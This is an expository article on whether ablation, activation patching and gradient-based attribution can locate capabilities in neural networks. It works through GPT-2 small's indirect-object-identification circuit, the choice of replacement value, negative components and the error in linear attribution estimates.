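# Whether ablation and attribution locate capabilities in neural networks when effects are distributed and signed

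## What a claim to have located a capability says

Localisation is the attempt to identify which parts of a trained neural network produce a particular capability. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. The usual procedure resembles a lesion study in neuroscience. Researchers remove or replace one part at a time, observe how the behaviour changes, and conclude that the capability is located where the effect was largest. Other methods need less computation because they estimate each part's effect without a separate experiment. This estimate, called an attribution score, usually comes from gradients (how fast the output changes as the part's activity changes).

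That conclusion is open to doubt because effects are often spread over many interdependent parts, and because the network performs better without some parts.

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a direction in activation space. A capability is success on a range of tasks of one kind, though in practice researchers have to use a single task and a single metric as a proxy for it. A localisation claim is a claim that a small, named set of components is responsible for a capability, and most of the difficulty is in defining "responsible".

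### The transformer as a running sum

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

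Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this design that most localisation work relies on. Every position has a residual stream, a vector that starts as the token's embedding. Each component reads from the stream and adds a vector of its own back into it, so the final state is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_c o_c$$

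Here $x_0$ is the embedding and $o_c$ is what component $c$ wrote. After a normalisation step, the model compares the final state with one vector $u$ per word in its vocabulary, and each comparison gives that word's logit, the raw score behind its probability. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer:

$$\text{logit difference} = (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot \text{norm}(x_{\text{final}})$$

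If the normalisation scale stays fixed, this expression splits into one term per component. Each term gives the amount its component contributes towards the right answer or the wrong one, which explains why people started assigning credit to individual components.

But $o_c$ depends on what earlier components wrote, so removing one of them changes the input to everything later. The sum divides up the result of one run and doesn't measure what the result would have been with a component missing.

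### The running example

The standard model for this work is GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John", the subject. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI).

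GPT-2 small does this task well. Over 100,000 generated examples, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. But the right name's average probability was only 49%, so a good deal of probability went to other words, which the logit difference doesn't measure. A component that raised both names' logits equally would score zero on this metric.

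Wang and colleagues explained the behaviour with a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they say carries out the task. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with heads and layers both counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
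| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal the repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repeat by way of the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the last word and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
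| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are gone |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to |

Whether this set is "small" depends on the unit of counting. It contains 18% of the model's heads, but the paper reports 1.1% because it counts each head separately at each token position. The researchers also left the MLPs, the normalisation and the embeddings intact, so their claim is about attention heads only and assumes that the rest of the model keeps working.

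The negative name movers make a sign convention necessary. The signed effect of a component is performance with the component intact minus performance with it removed or replaced:

$$e_c = P(\text{intact}) - P(c \text{ removed or replaced})$$

If removing a head cuts the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.06, its effect is +0.5 and the head helps, whereas if the difference rises to 4.06, the effect is −0.5 and the head hurts. Wang and colleagues report the change that follows an intervention, which has the opposite sign, so the signs of their figures must be reversed to match this convention. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 then have positive effects, while 10.7 and 11.10 are negative components. For a metric such as loss, where lower is better, performance is the negative of the loss. A component is negative only relative to a task, a metric and a way of intervening, and the same head can help when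 one of these changes.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Someone who says a set of components is responsible for a capability may mean that the components are necessary (the capability is lost without them), that they are sufficient (the capability remains when only they are working), that they are specific (interfering with them changes this capability but not others), or that they hold the relevant information (an observer could read what the task requires from their activity).

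A toy network that repeats a name, among other tasks, shows how much these differ. The embedding puts the name in the residual stream, and the final step prints it in response to a "go" signal there. Components A and B each write such a signal, always the same vector, on every prompt and for every task. The final step needs both signals in one version of the network, while either is enough in another. Component C adds a slight extra push towards printing, only on name-repeating prompts, but the network prints the name with or without it. Component D copies the name, whenever the prompt contains one, into a direction that nothing later reads.

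| Component | Necessary | Sufficient | Specific | Holds the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, when both signals are needed | yes | no | no | no |
| A, when either signal will do | no | yes | no | no |
| C | no | no | yes | no |
| D | no | no | no | yes |

The two versions of A are an AND gate and an OR gate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that breaking components one at a time reveals both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate. Restoring components one at a time, in a network where everything is broken, reveals both inputs of the OR gate but neither input of the AND gate.

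Even a clear definition doesn't settle which experiment to run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Its test is to copy the component's activity from a run on an informative input into a run on an uninformative one and see whether the behaviour appears. Component A in the OR network meets the definition but fails the test, because its output is the same in both runs, so the swap changes nothing.

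Real models show the same gaps. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports a search for the smallest set of heads sufficient for IOI in GPT-2 small, with interventions at the last token. The search found three of the four S-inhibition heads. No pair of heads scored above 0.466, against a threshold of 0.9. The set includes none of the name movers, which write the answer, but those heads still run downstream and respond to the signal that reaches them. "Sufficient" here therefore means enough to steer a working network, which is a much weaker claim than enough to do the task.

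Specificity fails in a different way. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared indirect object identification (IOI) in the larger GPT-2 medium with a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 appeared in both circuits. Those heads look more like machinery for picking one item from several candidates in the text, so it would be odd to call them the location of IOI. Such overlap isn't automatic. A published circuit for comparing numbers had essentially no overlap with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, though the researchers say they had no exact way to measure overlap.

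As for holding information, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing, a method for finding the layers that matter when a model recalls a fact, does not indicate which layer to edit to change that fact. The paper suggests this is because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Finding where a fact passes through therefore doesn't seem to establish where someone can overwrite it.

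Calling a set of components "the" circuit adds a fifth claim, that no other set would do. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that interventions on one set can't show this, because other pathways may work equally well. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That count depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal claims, and they acknowledge that such verbs may be only disciplinary habit.

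### A location is not yet a mechanism

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues argue that even a set of heads that passed all four tests would fall short of an explanation. They use a standard account from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism consists of parts, their activities, and the organisation that lets them produce the phenomenon together. They say many interpretability studies only find the parts. A study may locate a neuron that affects the behaviour without specifying how the neuron works, which gives a false sense of understanding. They suspect that the fact-editing failure arose this way, and that the prediction about editing might have been better if someone had spelled out step by step what the traced layers do.

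Their remedy is to describe a capability at four levels, which they illustrate with factual recall. At the first level, the system fills in the missing part of a triple, such as (France, capital, blank). At the second, one possible algorithm boosts every attribute associated with France and every attribute associated with "capital", combines the two, and selects the strongest. The third level is the basic operations the algorithm needs, and one candidate is a memory that matches patterns to stored values. Particular layers enter only at the fourth level, and an ablation result is evidence about that level alone. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) made much the same case in parallel, using the example of a cash register, which adds but could do so in decimal or binary, and with gears or silicon.

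Vilas and colleagues criticize stopping early, but they accept incomplete sketches as a useful stage. They name the IOI study as a good example of going further because it assigns a function to each group of heads. An engineer who only wants to switch off a capability might reply that its location is enough. Joshi and colleagues answer a similar pragmatic view by arguing that success on the tested prompts carries over to new ones only if the evidence has ruled out other internal explanations. That requirement seems right for anything safety-critical but rather demanding for exploratory work.

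*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the inference from a location to a mechanism into steps, each with its own kind of evidence. Information can be present in a component without the network using it, a component can matter causally while its role stays unknown, and the roles of several components can be known while the dependencies between them are not. Researchers should also treat the choice of unit (neuron, head, direction) as a hypothesis, check which parts of an account survive a change of task or model, and ask at every step how much of the result comes from the way they measured it.

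Hu and colleagues use examples from animals to show why an effect alone doesn't establish what role a region plays. Briefly silencing a song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but permanent damage to the same region impairs singing only temporarily. Sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect overstates what the region itself contributes. In mice planning a movement, activity in a motor area recovers quickly after researchers silence one hemisphere, but doesn't recover in time after they silence both. Both experiments are needed to show that each hemisphere can restore activity in the other. Hu and colleagues offer no new experiments, no thresholds for when a step is complete, and no principle that deals with the sign of an effect.

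### The premises of the inference

The inference from "removing this component has a large effect" to "the capability is here" depends on assumptions that papers seldom state. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them in part. A second audit of 30 papers gave the same result, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence about what the full texts contain. For experiments that swap activity between runs, Lin and Liu list three such assumptions: the chosen components cover every causal pathway, the swap doesn't activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive, and the metric reflects the property of interest.

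For the inference from effect to place, four premises have to hold.

1. The intervention removes only the component's contribution. It must not push the rest of the network into states it never normally enters, or set off a response elsewhere that hides part of the damage. "Ablation and activation patching" and "Compensation by the remaining components" test this premise, and "Attribution scores and maps" asks how well estimates can replace the intervention.

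2. The effect belongs to the component and not to its combination with others. In the AND network, removing A destroys the behaviour and so does removing B, and adding the two effects counts the same loss twice. The tests are in "What it means for a capability to be distributed" and "Why effects measured one at a time do not add up".

3. A large effect marks the place of the capability. This can fail even when the first two premises hold. If a single component supplied the toy network's "go" signal, removing it would stop every task the network performs, and nothing about names would be in it. "How far capabilities have been located in language models" compares this premise with the record.

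4. A small or negative effect marks absence. In the OR network, A and B each have an effect of zero, although the behaviour depends on having one of them. The negative name movers have negative effects and are still part of the published IOI circuit. "Components that lower performance", "How rankings and circuit metrics treat the sign of an effect" and "How neuroscience treats lesions that improve performance" test this premise.

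## Ablation and activation patching

### One intervention, step by step

To measure a component's effect, a researcher runs the network twice on the same prompt, once normally and once with the component's output overwritten, so that every later layer computes from the altered residual stream. The signed effect is the difference in the network's output between the two runs. If the replacement value comes from another input, the researcher first runs the network on that input and stores the value.

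TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an interpretability software library, measures an average logit difference of 3.55 for GPT-2 small on eight IOI prompts. Setting the output of head 9.9, the strongest name mover, to zero at the last word lowers this to 2.92, a signed effect of +0.63. But the head's own term in the residual-stream sum is 2.99, and subtracting it would have predicted a logit difference of 0.57. Most of the gap arises because later heads' outputs change when 9.9 is removed (see "Compensation by the remaining components").

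### Four replacement values

Let $o_c(x)$ be what component $c$ outputs on input $x$, and let $P(x;\, o_c \leftarrow v)$ be performance on $x$ when the value $v$ takes its place. The signed effect, averaged over prompts, is

$$e_c = \mathbb{E}_x\left[P(x) - P(x;\, o_c \leftarrow v)\right]$$

The kinds of ablation differ only in $v$.

| Ablation | Replacement value $v$ | What the effect measures |
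|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The loss of everything the component writes, including any part that never varies |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[o_c(x')]$, the average over a reference set | The loss of whatever varies across the reference set |
| Resample | $o_c(x')$, for another input $x'$ drawn at random | The loss of the right information plus the arrival of wrong information |
| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that gives the lowest loss | The least the network can lose when the component carries nothing about the input |

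*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average, $o_c(x) = \mu_c + \delta_c(x)$. Zero ablation removes both terms, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation. Component A's "go" vector in the toy network never varies, so mean and resample ablation replace it with an identical vector, which has no effect. Optimal ablation also shows no effect, since keeping the vector does not increase the loss, so only zero ablation shows that the AND network needs A.

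The reference set also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats. If they had averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, the average would still have contained the information that a name repeats, because one does in every IOI sentence. A head that signalled only this fact would then have seemed to do nothing. They also took a separate average for each sentence template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role within each average.

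In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) ask how well a model could have done without a given component. They replace the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss, which they find by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. No other replacement that carries no information about the input can do better, because the expected loss from a randomly drawn value is an average of the losses from constants. They measure loss as the distance between the ablated model's output and the full model's output. With a distance such as KL divergence, the result is never negative, so it can't distinguish a component that helps from one that hurts.

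### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input by its activation on another input that the researcher has chosen for the purpose. One pair from the TransformerLens tutorial is:

- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to"
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to"

The correct answer is "Mary" for the clean prompt and "John" for the corrupted one. The score is always the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The model scores +3.34 on the clean prompt and −3.20 on the corrupted one, a difference of 6.54.

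Noising patches a corrupted activation into a clean run. For head 9.9, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt, stores the head's output, inserts it into a run on the clean prompt, and sees how far the score falls from +3.34. Denoising patches a clean activation into a corrupted run. The researcher stores the head's output on the clean prompt, inserts it into a run on the corrupted prompt, and sees how far the score rises from −3.20. Dividing by the distance between the two prompts puts both results on one scale:

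$$\text{noising} = \frac{3.34 - \text{patched}}{6.54} \qquad \text{denoising} = \frac{\text{patched} + 3.20}{6.54}$$

Suppose noising a head lowered the score to 2.34 and denoising it raised the score to −2.20. Both effects would be +0.15. A negative component's clean activation pushes towards the wrong answer, so both effects would normally be negative.

TransformerLens reports a denoising sweep over every head, averaged over the eight prompts. The heads that stand out are 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9, which detect the repeated name, the S-inhibition heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and three late heads, 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10. Patching the whole residual stream shows where the information travels. In early layers, a patch at the second mention of the name restores nearly all of the difference. Around layers 7 and 8 the information moves to the last word, and after that only a patch there restores the difference.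 These results are remarkably close to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by much slower work, given that the procedure is quick and starts with no hypothesis about the heads, but they miss the backup name movers.

Noising and denoising can disagree badly about the same network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer reads both words and raises the logit for "Prize". Noising the head, the neuron or the embeddings breaks the completion, so all of them look necessary. But among these, only denoising the neuron restores it, because the neuron's stored output already contains the result of the head's work. A late component with a high denoising score may therefore be getting credit for everything upstream of it.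 ("Why effects measured one at a time do not add up" gives the causal quantity that each procedure estimates.)

Path patching is a finer version of activation patching that sends the replaced output only to selected later components, while the rest of the network receives the original. Wang and colleagues used it to show that the name movers affect the logits directly rather than through other heads. Ordinary patching can't separate direct from indirect effects.

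### What the corrupted prompt can reveal

Patching a component that produces the same output on both prompts, as component A does, has no effect, however much the behaviour depends on it. In the pair above, whatever makes the model predict a person's name rather than another kind of word works identically in both runs, so patching can't detect it.

*How to think about activation patching* treats isolating what differs between two closely matched prompts as the main reason to patch. A model runs many circuits at once on any input, and comparing matched prompts cancels out the circuits that both use. The result therefore covers only the difference between the prompts, on the kind of text they come from.

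A head's output depends on where it attends and on what it copies from there, and researchers can patch the two separately. In the TransformerLens tutorial, patching only the attention pattern of name mover 9.9 has a large effect, while patching only the copied content has almost none. John and Mary appear at the same places in the first clause of both prompts, so the content available for copying barely differs between them. The small effect therefore doesn't show that the content is unimportant to the task.

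*How to use and interpret activation patching* lists other corruptions of the same sentence. In the clean version, the names appear in the order "John and Mary … John".

| Corrupted names | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name repeats |
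| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All components relevant to the task |

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the choice of corruption matters in GPT-2 small. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they changed the second mention of the subject to the other name, they detected only one of the three name movers. Nearly every variant of the method detected all three when they corrupted the first two names instead. So a small patching effect is weak evidence that a head is not involved until several different corruptions give the same result.

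### Lost function or damage

Premise 1 requires the intervention to remove only the component's contribution. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can lower performance. It can delete information that later layers need, which is the loss the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Later layers then process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and produce incoherent results.

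Replacing a component's activation with zero is questionable because zero is not necessarily a neutral value. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on the average activation as a fixed offset, and they found zero ablation noisy. Zero ablation is still common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary but uses it for the main experiments, with mean ablation as a check.

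Li and Janson compared the methods on IOI for every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small. Their benchmark was counterfactual ablation, a form of noising that replaces a component's activation with the one it has when the same sentence contains different random names.

| Ablation | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
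|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

They argue that any loss above the optimal figure is spoofing, since the best constant reveals no more about the input than the other replacements do. Spoofing would then account for about 89% of the loss increase measured by zero ablation for the median component. This seems to overstate the problem a little. Part of the excess may come from losing a constant signal that the network needs, as with component A, and deleting the head would remove that signal too. But the rank correlation is also low, which is harder to excuse because it means that the components' order of importance changes as well as the size of their effects.

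The choice of ablation method also affects how good a whole circuit looks. Li and Janson compared the hand-made IOI circuit with circuits found by an optimisation algorithm. When they ablated everything outside the circuit with mean, resample or counterfactual values, the algorithm found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the hand-made one. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss.

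In other models, the choice between zero and mean ablation hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five most important heads for maths word problems in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests why. Across grammatical tasks, the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In those five models the average activation is almost exactly zero, so replacing an activation with zero or with its average inserts nearly the same number. GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero, which matters because much circuit research uses GPT-2.

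The disagreement can extend to the sign of an effect. In a small 2026 experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B, a researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of layer 12. It breaks activations down into thousands of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. To find which attention head drove the feature, the researcher ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 sequences of the form A B … A.

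| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation clearly identifies one head, L12H3, while mean ablation identifies none. L12H3's signed effect on the feature is +57% under zero ablation and −7% under mean ablation. The researcher concluded that the apparent circuit had disappeared, and attributed the zero-ablation result to the zero value pushing the network outside its normal range.

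Another possible explanation is that mean ablation left L12H3's signal in place. The mean came from the same A B … A sequences, all of which contain a repeat. If L12H3 signals "something repeats here" in much the same way every time, its average output still carries that signal. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over sentences without a repeated name. An average over text without repeats would help to separate the two explanations, but the experiment included neither that nor resample ablation, and it covered only one layer of one model. Even so, it shows that a claim of the form "this head drives this feature" can depend entirely on the replacement value. Ablating head 6 lowered a different feature by about 30% with either method.

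### When ablation removes more than the component

A different failure of premise 1 has nothing to do with the replacement value. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, studied convolutional networks that label every position in a long sequence. One task was to say which of two ancestral populations each stretch of a chromosome came from. These networks contain blocks that widen the span of positions each output can draw on, and each block has its own normalisation layers. A normalisation layer computes

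$$z_t = \gamma\,\frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at position $t$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a set of activations. If that set covers the whole sequence, every position receives a summary of every other position, however narrow the convolutions are. When labels come in long runs, this summary alone nearly gives the answer.

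Removing the widening blocks from a trained network also removes their normalisation layers, which form part of this shared path. Tian compared the loss after removing the blocks with the loss of a new network trained without them.

| Normalisation statistics | Accuracy lost by ablation (points) | Accuracy lost by retraining without the blocks (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each position | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
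| Along the sequence (instance normalisation) | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Along the sequence (group normalisation) | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

On real human genomes the ratio was 16. Ordinary compensation and relearning can't explain a factor of nine or more, because they were equally possible with separate statistics, where the ratio stayed close to one. The ablation figures correctly measure what the trained network loses, but it is a mistake to attribute that loss to the blocks' wider span, because a network without that span does almost as well.

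Transformers normalise each token separately, so GPT-2 doesn't have this path between positions. When Tian pooled the statistics along the sequence in a transformer, accuracy changed by about a quarter of a percentage point. But a transformer's components do share a normalisation step at each position, so ablating one can change the contributions of the others. In the TransformerLens tutorial, zeroing head 9.9 reduced the final normalisation's divisor by about 4%, which slightly enlarged every other component's contribution.

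### Activations from real inputs

The standard response to the worry about damage is to patch with activations from real, closely matched prompts, so that each inserted value is one the component produces on real text. Zhang and Nanda give good evidence for this approach. They corrupted the second mention of the subject in IOI sentences either by swapping in the other name or by adding random noise to the word's embedding. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a swap, they showed the same pattern with the names exchanged, but after noise they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference in the swapped runs but only about half of it in the noisy ones.

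Noise also gave duplicate-token head 0.10 a negative effect, although this head helps on normal prompts. Some components may therefore appear negative only because the intervention disrupted the circuit around them.

Li and Janson's results also support the reply. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 88.9% of the loss under counterfactual ablation, so matched prompts seem to add little spoofing when a single component changes. The reply still faces three difficulties.

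The input that supplies replacement activations has to be well matched as well as real. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 48% with zero ablation and to 50% with mean ablation. Inserting activations from random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text lowered it to between 18% and 27%, with the generated text lowering it most. Mean ablation can also fall outside the normal range, even though it averages real activations. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which places ablations on a single dose axis, reports that this happens on 40% of prompt pairs for name mover 9.6 and on 8% for 9.9.

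Patching can also combine activations that are each normal but may never occur together in ordinary use. After a patch, for example, one component carries information about Mary while its neighbours carry information about John. The problem appears to grow as more components change together. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, Li and Janson could reach 32% lower loss when they ablated the rest of the network with optimal constants instead of counterfactual activations.

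Finally, the method needs a suitable second prompt. IOI has one because changing a single name changes the answer and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. Li and Janson note that such pairs may be difficult or impossible to construct for more general behaviours. It is hard to say, for example, how to corrupt a maths word problem so that only mathematical ability is removed. The Llama study of maths heads relied mainly on zero ablation, which needs no second prompt but gives the least assurance that the heads themselves contributed the lost performance.

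## Attribution scores and maps

Testing components by intervention requires a separate run of the network for each one. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but researchers also want to test the connections between components, and the same model has 32,491 of those (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Attribution scores avoid the separate runs by estimating all the effects from a single gradient calculation.

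### One gradient for every component

Attribution patching estimates what noising each component would do. Let $a$ be a component's output on the clean prompt, $a'$ its output on the corrupted prompt, and $P(a)$ the performance as a function of that output, with everything else about the clean run unchanged. A Taylor expansion around the clean output gives

$$P(a') = P(a) + \nabla P(a) \cdot (a' - a) + \text{higher-order terms}$$

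Dropping the higher-order terms and rearranging gives an estimate of the signed effect:

$$\hat{e}_c = (a - a') \cdot \nabla P(a)$$

The researcher runs the corrupted prompt and then the clean prompt, storing every component's output each time, and backpropagates the metric through the clean run. This single backward pass computes the gradient at every component, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for the whole network. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) extended the method to connections in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. The score for a connection is the change in the sending component's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiving component's input.

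The estimate is exact if the metric responds linearly to the component. Otherwise it can be badly wrong, because it extrapolates from the rate of change at the clean activation all the way to the corrupted one.

Direct logit attribution is cheaper still, since it needs neither a gradient nor a second prompt. It projects a component's output onto the difference between the two answer vectors:

$$s_c = \frac{(u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot o_c}{\sigma}$$

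where $\sigma$ is the divisor that the final normalisation used on that prompt. This is the component's own term in the residual-stream sum. As Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, point out, it misses whatever a component does by way of later layers, which makes it least informative about early ones. An S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit works by steering the name movers' attention, so most of its effect never shows up in its own term. The score can also be too high, as it is for head 9.9, because later heads make up for much of what the head wrote.

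### Maps over inputs

The same arithmetic produces the better-known maps that highlight pixels in an image or words in a prompt. These maps score parts of the input, and a neutral input, such as a black image, replaces the corrupted prompt. For an IOI sentence, an input map might highlight the names, which would show that the answer depended on them but not which heads used them. A map over components can single out head 9.9 but doesn't show which word the head attended to.

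### When the gradient is flat

Suppose the metric is the probability of the right name, normalized over the two names. This probability is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the logit difference. Suppose also that $d$ is 6 with a component's clean output and would be 0 with its corrupted output.

Patching the component lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.500, a true effect of +0.498. But at $d = 6$ the probability is close to its maximum, so the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0025. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the change of 6 and gives a score of +0.015, which makes the component look almost irrelevant.

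Using the logit difference as the metric would fix this case, because $d$ doesn't flatten, but it wouldn't help with flat regions inside the network, such as where an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one word.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients for this problem. Their method averages the gradient along the straight line between the baseline and the actual value. Applied to one component's output with $m$ steps, it becomes

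$$\hat{e}_c = (a - a') \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla P\left(a' + \tfrac{k}{m}(a - a')\right)$$

In the example, with five steps, the gradients are taken at $d$ = 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6. The slopes there are 0.178, 0.076, 0.026, 0.008 and 0.002. Their average is 0.058, and multiplying it by 6 gives +0.349. With twenty steps, the result is +0.460.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, with enough steps, the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the two outputs. They call this property completeness. When only one component changes, its score therefore converges to the true patching effect.

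Doing this separately for every component would bring back most of the computation. Hanna and colleagues introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which instead blends the word embeddings of the two prompts, runs the network on each blend, and uses the gradients from the same few runs for every connection. But a component's output no longer moves in a straight line from $a'$ to $a$, so the convergence guarantee doesn't carry over to individual scores. Hanna and colleagues settled on five steps.

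They judged circuits by faithfulness, meaning how well a circuit preserves the full model's behaviour when corrupted activations replace everything outside it. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as circuits from plain attribution patching, and on many tasks they were more faithful. Circuits built from real activation patching were sometimes more faithful than both. All these circuits were built using absolute scores, which matters for the reasons given in "How rankings and circuit metrics treat the sign of an effect".

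Blending also makes KL divergence usable as a metric. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the normal ones, so it is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been patched. Its gradient at the clean run is therefore zero, and plain attribution patching gives every component a score of zero.

### Error from the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the terms that the linear estimate drops. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the main part of the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$. They divide its size by the size of the score:

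$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2|\hat{e}_c|}$$

A value of $\tilde{R}$ well below 1 suggests that the score is reliable, while a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the score and could reverse its sign. In the probability example, $\tilde{R}$ is about 3, so it would correctly flag the near-zero score as unreliable.

The dropped term can also serve as a correction, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. One correction isn't enough for a large change, so Zhang and Wang split the change into smaller steps and correct each one.

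| Estimate of the component's effect in the example | Value |
|---|---|
| True effect | +0.498 |
| Attribution patching | +0.015 |
| Attribution patching with one second-order correction | +0.059 |
| Average of five gradients | +0.349 |
| Five steps, each with a second-order correction | +0.488 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step correction reduced the error by up to 82%. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task at that scale.

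Their more important finding is that the error seems to come mostly from the curvature of the whole network's response, rather than that of the component's own activation function. Across three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750%, worse than not correcting at all. It seems that nobody can tell whether a component's score is trustworthy by inspecting the component alone.

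Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced relevance patching (RelP), which changes the backward pass instead. It keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for distributing a network's output over its inputs. The propagation rules mostly hold nonlinear parts constant. For example, they treat the normalisation divisor as a fixed number. If an activation function multiplies its input $x$ by a varying factor $\Phi(x)$, they fix that factor at its value on the original prompt. The slope is then the ratio of the function's output to its input, which can stay large where the tangent is flat.

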